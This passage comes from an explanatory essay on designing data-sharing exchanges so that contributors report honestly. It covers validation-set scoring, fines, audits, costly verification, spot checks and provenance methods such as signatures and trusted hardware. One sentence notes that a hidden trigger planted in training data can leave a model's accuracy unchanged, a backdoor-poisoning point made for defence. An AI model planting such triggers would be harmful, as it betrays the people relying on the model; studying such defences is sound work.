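Duplicating data worked almost as well here as sharing it honestly, and slightly better on the blood-cell images. Sim and colleagues explain that the prior for those images was too uncertain, so copies made the predictions more confident and, in this case, more accurate. Duplication could also help when another contributor's data were very noisy, because the extra copies outweighed the noisy records.

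The guarantee weakens if the validation set is poor. When the researchers added a little noise to the validation outcomes, contributors still earned the most by being honest. With more noise, a contributor could gain by submitting half its data or by corrupting some of its own outcomes. Both make the predictions less confident, and the score penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

The hospital example shows roughly how accurate the secret data must be. Suppose the operator uses the mutual-information score and holds 20 secret records from patients with a different true mean. If a hospital with 20 records expects this difference to exceed about 3.4 points, it does better to submit only ten. A difference of that size, a third of a standard deviation, could easily arise between two hospitals' patients.

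Rewards can also exceed the operator's budget, because the score has no upper limit. The operator can cap the reward, but a contributor that reaches the cap by duplicating its data then earns as much as an honest one.

Sim and colleagues also count some generated data as truthful. They define the true dataset as one that captures everything the contributor knows, so a rotated copy of a photograph may belong in it. They suggest that the operator add such data itself, so that contributors have no reason to.

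### Why the validation set has to stay secret

Suppose a contributor has two heads and two tails, and learns that the secret set has three heads in four flips. It scores 0.17 if it reports honestly and 0.36 if it hides one tail. If it can invent flips, it can submit thousands with 75% heads and score 0.75.

Chen, Qi and colleagues show how the same temptation arises in machine learning. They used small sets of images in which one feature was irrelevant to the task, such as the background colour behind a handwritten digit. They either removed mislabelled images or removed the same number of images to make the irrelevant feature as common as in the test set. The table shows how each kind of removal changed the information score and the model's accuracy on the test set.

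| Images | Accuracy: mislabelled removed, matched to test | Information: mislabelled removed, matched to test |
|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | +0.3, +0.5 points | +13.6, −14.0 |
| Aircraft and cars | +7.3, +0.8 points | +1.5, −4.7 |
| Cats and dogs | +2.7, +1.0 points | +21.0, −2.8 |

An exchange that paid for test accuracy would have rewarded both steps, although the second removed good data. Even when the test set is secret, accuracy can also fail to reveal a hidden trigger that a contributor has planted in its data. Sim and colleagues point out that such a trigger can leave the model's most likely answers, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged.

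Rewards can also leak information about the secret set. In the hospital example, a contributor that knows how many records the set contains can calculate its average from the scores for two submissions of equal size but different averages. An operator that runs many rounds therefore has to use fresh held-out data or delay and combine its payments.

### Using contributors' own data as the yardstick

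An operator without a validation set can build one from the submissions. In Sim and colleagues' version, the operator splits each submission at random, for example into 75% for training and 25% for testing. It then uses each contributor's test part in turn as $T^*$ and calculates every contributor's Shapley value. Each contributor receives the sum of its Shapley values over the other contributors' test parts.

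The data held out from a contributor for testing must not count towards that contributor's own reward. Otherwise, a contributor with two records could replace both with their average. The copy left for training would then perfectly predict the copy held out for testing, whichever one the operator chose.

Honesty usually earned the most in the experiments with this version. But when the operator set aside half of each submission for testing, duplicating records earned more than honesty on the simulated data. The researchers think the copies restored information that the split had removed, and recommend keeping the test parts small. Because this version also judges each submission against other contributors' submissions, honesty is still best only if the others are honest. One contributor's mislabelled records can also lower the rewards of honest contributors, because the honest contributors'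 data fail to predict those records.

### How large a fine has to be

An operator can also use a test to decide whom to fine. Let $G$ be what a contributor gains from a lie, $F$ the fine, $p$ the probability that the test flags the lie and $q$ the false alarm rate. An honest contributor expects to pay $qF$, while a liar gains $G$ and expects to pay $pF$. Honesty is at least as good if

$$(p - q)F \ge G.$$

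The hospital that collects five records and submits 20 draws from a curve fitted to them sees its loss fall from 0.400 to 0.256 under the 20-record minimum, a gain of 0.144. Comparing its submission with 20 honest records flags it 26% of the time, but also flags an honest hospital 5% of the time. Faking therefore raises the chance of a fine by 21 percentage points, so the fine must be at least 0.144/0.21, or about 0.69, to cancel the gain. Each honest hospital then pays about 0.035 in fines on average, which the operator can refund by giving every member the same fixed sum.

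A fine that deters this lie may not deter others. The table gives the fine needed for four lies, tested in the same way.

| What the hospital does | Gain | Chance of being flagged | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents 20 records that average 10 too high | 0.192 | 89% | 0.23 |
| Collects two, submits 20 fitted draws | 0.173 | 42% | 0.46 |
| Collects five, submits 20 fitted draws | 0.144 | 26% | 0.69 |
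| Collects 19, adds one equal to their average | 0.010 | 5.3% | 3.2 |

The smallest lie takes the largest fine to deter, because as the lie shrinks, the chance of detection falls faster than the gain. With a fine of 0.69, a hospital does best to collect nine records and make up eleven more that leave the average unchanged. Its loss, including expected fines, is about 0.38, compared with 0.43 for an honest hospital. If all 25 hospitals did this, the pool would contain 225 genuine records instead of 500.

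A fine of 3.2 would deter hospitals from inventing even a single record. But honest hospitals would pay an average of 0.16 each in mistaken fines, nearly as much as they spend on collecting data. A refund would cover that average, but an honest hospital fined by mistake would still lose eight times the 0.40 it expected to lose in total.

### Checking records at their source

Fines can be much smaller if an auditor can look up the patient behind a record and never mistakes a genuine record for a fake. Suppose the auditor checks one of a hospital's 20 records, chosen at random. A hospital with $f$ fakes is caught with probability $f/20$ and saves at most $0.01f$. A fine of 0.20 therefore deters any number of fakes, and honest hospitals pay nothing. If the auditor visits only one hospital in ten, the fine has to be 2.

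An exchange that can't fine its members can expel them. Working alone raises a hospital's loss from 0.4 to 2, so expulsion is roughly equivalent to a fine of 1.6. Visiting one hospital in eight and checking one record at each would be enough to deter fabrication.

This audit can't detect filtering. To find missing records, the auditor has to start with the hospital's list of patients, pick one and look for that patient in the submission. If a hospital has hidden five of its 25 patients, each check has a 20% chance of finding a hidden one.

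### Which claims are worth checking

Economists call this subject costly verification. In a 2014 model by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, someone has one item to give to one of several candidates who want it, and checking a candidate's claim costs money. Erlanson and Kleiner (2020) summarise the best rule in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*. One candidate, chosen in advance, gets the item unless another claims a value above a threshold, in which case it goes to the candidate with the highest value after subtracting the cost of checking.

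Erlanson and Kleiner study a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to adopt a policy. Each participant either casts a simple vote, which has a fixed weight, or makes a specific claim about how good or bad the policy would be. The decision-maker discounts each claim by the cost of checking it, then adopts the policy if the sum of the votes and discounted claims is positive. It checks a claim only if the decision would have been different had that participant cast a simple vote instead.

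Suppose a hospital claims that a treatment is worth 10 and checking this would cost 2, so the claim counts as 8. A simple vote in favour counts as 3. If the other participants' votes and claims add up to −6, the hospital's claim changes the decision, and the operator checks it. If they add up to −1, a simple vote would have been enough, so checking the claim would waste money.

Giving simple votes a fixed weight ignores some information but requires fewer checks. Participants with a weak case already have some influence, so they gain less by exaggerating. An exchange could apply the same idea by giving every member modest access to the pool without an audit and auditing only those that claim full access. The proof may not apply to hospitals studying the same treatment, because it assumes that participants' private information is independent.

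In these models, a check always reveals the truth. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) describes another approach, probabilistic verification, in which the chance of catching a lie depends on both the truth and the claim. Partial verification is the special case where that chance is either zero or one. The statistical tests above are probabilistic, since they are more likely to catch a hospital with two genuine records than a hospital with five.

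Larger fines can let an operator check fewer participants. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) proves that if participants' possible types are bounded and fines can be large, an operator can achieve any goal by checking only a constant number of participants on average, however many there are. The mechanism also makes honesty easy to recognise as the best choice, because the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of lying. When fines are limited, the operator can sometimes compensate with more frequent checks. A hospital exchange has less freedom to raise fines, because honest members would pay more when a false alarm flags them.

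### Spot checks with and without peer comparison

If an operator can check some reports against the truth, it might seem sensible to use peer comparison for the rest. Gao and colleagues found that this can increase the number of checks needed. They compared it with a simpler rule, which rewards a participant for agreeing with a trusted report when there is one and pays a fixed amount otherwise. Let $c$ be the cost of doing the work carefully, and $\Delta$ the amount by which careful work raises the expected reward in a check. Honest effort is a dominant strategy if the probability of a check is at least

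$$p = \frac{c}{\Delta}.$$

In the next example, their students grade one another's essays. Half the essays deserve to pass, a student who reads carefully gives the right grade 90% of the time, and a teacher is always right. A student earns 1 point for agreeing with another grader about an essay and loses 1 point if the student's grade matches one given to an unrelated essay. In a comparison with the teacher, careful grading earns 0.4 points on average, while grading by length earns nothing. If careful reading takes effort equivalent to 0.1 points, the teacher has to check a quarter of the grades.

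Now suppose the operator compares students with one another whenever the teacher doesn't check. Two careful students earn 0.32 each from this comparison, but two who both grade by length always agree and earn 0.50. For students to prefer everyone being careful to everyone grading by length, the probability of a check must satisfy

$$0.4p + 0.32(1-p) - 0.1 \ge 0.5(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be about 48%. Raising $p$ until a single student would abandon the length rule takes even more checks, about 67%. Gao and colleagues prove that the simple rule needs no more checks than any of the combined rules they examined. Some of them had already used the simple rule in a large class over three years, and reported that it worked well.

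An honest equilibrium can still exist without checks, since careful students in this example earn 0.32 from one another and spend only 0.1. The theorem is about the stronger requirement that nobody prefers the lazy equilibrium.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, view peer comparison more favourably. They ask what share of tasks an operator would have to check to motivate workers as well as a given peer method does. They simulated 50 workers labelling 500 items, with five workers per item and pay based on how workers ranked against one another. At moderate effort, simple agreement between workers did better than checking 60% of the items, and several more elaborate methods did slightly worse than checking 50%.

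Xu and colleagues assume that workers report whatever they see and decide only how hard to look. Their result suggests that peer comparison can measure effort well when workers don't coordinate, but it doesn't resolve the objection about essay length. For a data exchange, the choice depends on whether members have something other than genuine data to agree on, such as the output of a language model they can all use.

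### When a convincing lie costs money

Under the 20-record minimum, replacing one genuine record with a fake saves a hospital 0.01 and makes its estimate worse by about 0.0004. Fabrication is therefore no longer worthwhile once a convincing fake costs nearly as much as a real record. If most of the expense is in building a generator and each fake is then almost free, the generator must cost at least 0.19, the gain from inventing all 20 records, to deter fabrication.

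In the theory of evidence, a person can either show a document freely or not show it at all. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, study the cases in between, where anyone can present a false score at a cost. They cite parents who use fake addresses to get their children into popular schools, and doctors who put patients on stronger treatments to move them up the transplant waiting list. A high cost of faking isn't always reassuring, since patients may bear it, as in the second example.

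Costs like these can make it worthwhile for an exchange to tolerate some fake records. Suppose membership is worth 1.6 to a hospital, and each convincing fake costs 0.8. A hospital will then make at most two fakes to get in. If the exchange wants only hospitals with at least 18 genuine records, it can require 20. A hospital with 17 would need three fakes, which cost 2.4, so it stays out. The exchange admits the right members, but a hospital with 18 genuine records spends the full 1.6 benefit of membership on two fakes.

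The exchange could instead remove the reason to lie by making the reward rise no faster than the cost of a fake. A hospital that submits 17 records would be rejected, one that submits 18 would have a 50% chance of admission, and one that submits 19 would always be admitted. No hospital would gain by adding a fake, but the exchange would turn away half of the hospitals with 18 records, all of which it wanted to admit.

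Lacker and Weinberg found in 1989 that the best contract that prevents falsification can do worse than one that induces it. In a 2022 model, Perez-Richet and Skreta called falsification "productive" when it improves the final decision. In their newer framework, a contributor makes a claim about itself at no cost and also submits a score, which is costly to falsify. The best rule may involve asking the contributor to submit a particular false score, which may be chosen at random.

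This is another failure of the revelation principle. Zhang and colleagues credit Kephart and Conitzer (2016) with proving that, in their setting of lies that are either free or impossible, the principle holds exactly when the nested range condition does. Kephart and Conitzer also studied lies with costs in between. If the operator can charge fees, the usual proof extends to this case provided that

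$$c(A, C) \le c(A, B) + c(B, C),$$

where $c(A, B)$ is what it costs A to pass as B. When B used to get an outcome by posing as C, the operator now gives B that outcome for an honest report and charges the $c(B, C)$ it has saved. A could pose as B to get the same outcome, but it would pay at least as much as if it had posed as C directly. The condition holds if every fake record costs the same. It fails if one or two fakes are cheap and a third is very expensive to hide, as with the check that misses two fakes.

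Asking for several kinds of evidence can also help. Perez-Richet and Skreta report that Deneckere and Severinov (2022) came close to an efficient outcome by having people send many signals, even when each lie cost little. A hospital might have to supply a laboratory log, a consent form and a bill for each patient, and a fabricator would have to fake all three consistently.

### What proof of origin can establish

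Digital signatures can make some fakes practically impossible. A measuring device signs each reading with its secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the reading came from that device and hasn't been changed since. The table shows how signing would affect the manipulations in the hospital example.

| What the hospital does | Do device signatures expose it? |
|---|---|
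| Types in invented records or draws them from a fitted model | Yes, the records have no valid signature |
| Adds 10 to each genuine record | Yes, the signatures no longer match |
| Submits each record ten times | Yes, the copies have the same signature |
| Hides the five lowest of 25 records | Only if the device numbers its readings and the operator knows about every device |
| Measures the same two patients ten times each | No |

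A signature is also only as reliable as the device that produces it. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for signed photographs from its Z6III camera after a user made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken.

Some processors have secure hardware that can run a program in a sealed-off area and issue a signed statement of which program ran. In federated learning, this could show that a member used the agreed training program, but not that it trained on genuine records. The machine's owner may also be able to defeat the protection. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from up-to-date Intel processors, with a device that reads the traffic to a server's memory and costs less than $1,000 to build. Such an attack requires physical access to the server, which a contributor has if it keeps the server in its own building.

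Cryptographic proofs can let others check claims about records that stay confidential. A hospital can publish a commitment, a short code calculated from its whole dataset, which fixes the data without revealing them. If an auditor then picks records at random, the hospital can't change them after learning which were picked. With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital can show that its reported average comes from 20 signed records without revealing them. This would suit drug companies, which won't let competitors see their data. But an auditor can't tell from a commitment to 20 records that the hospital collected 25, or from a proof about signed readings whose blood pressure the device measured.

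Whether a hospital gains from staging measurements depends on how the cost of a record divides between recruiting the patient and taking the measurement. Suppose a record costs 0.01, with 0.008 for recruitment and 0.002 for measurement. A hospital could recruit two patients, measure each of them ten times and submit 20 readings with valid signatures. This would reduce its spending from 0.20 to 0.056 and its loss from 0.40 to 0.26. To prevent this, the exchange would need proof that the readings came from 20 different patients, for example from a registry that the hospital doesn't control.
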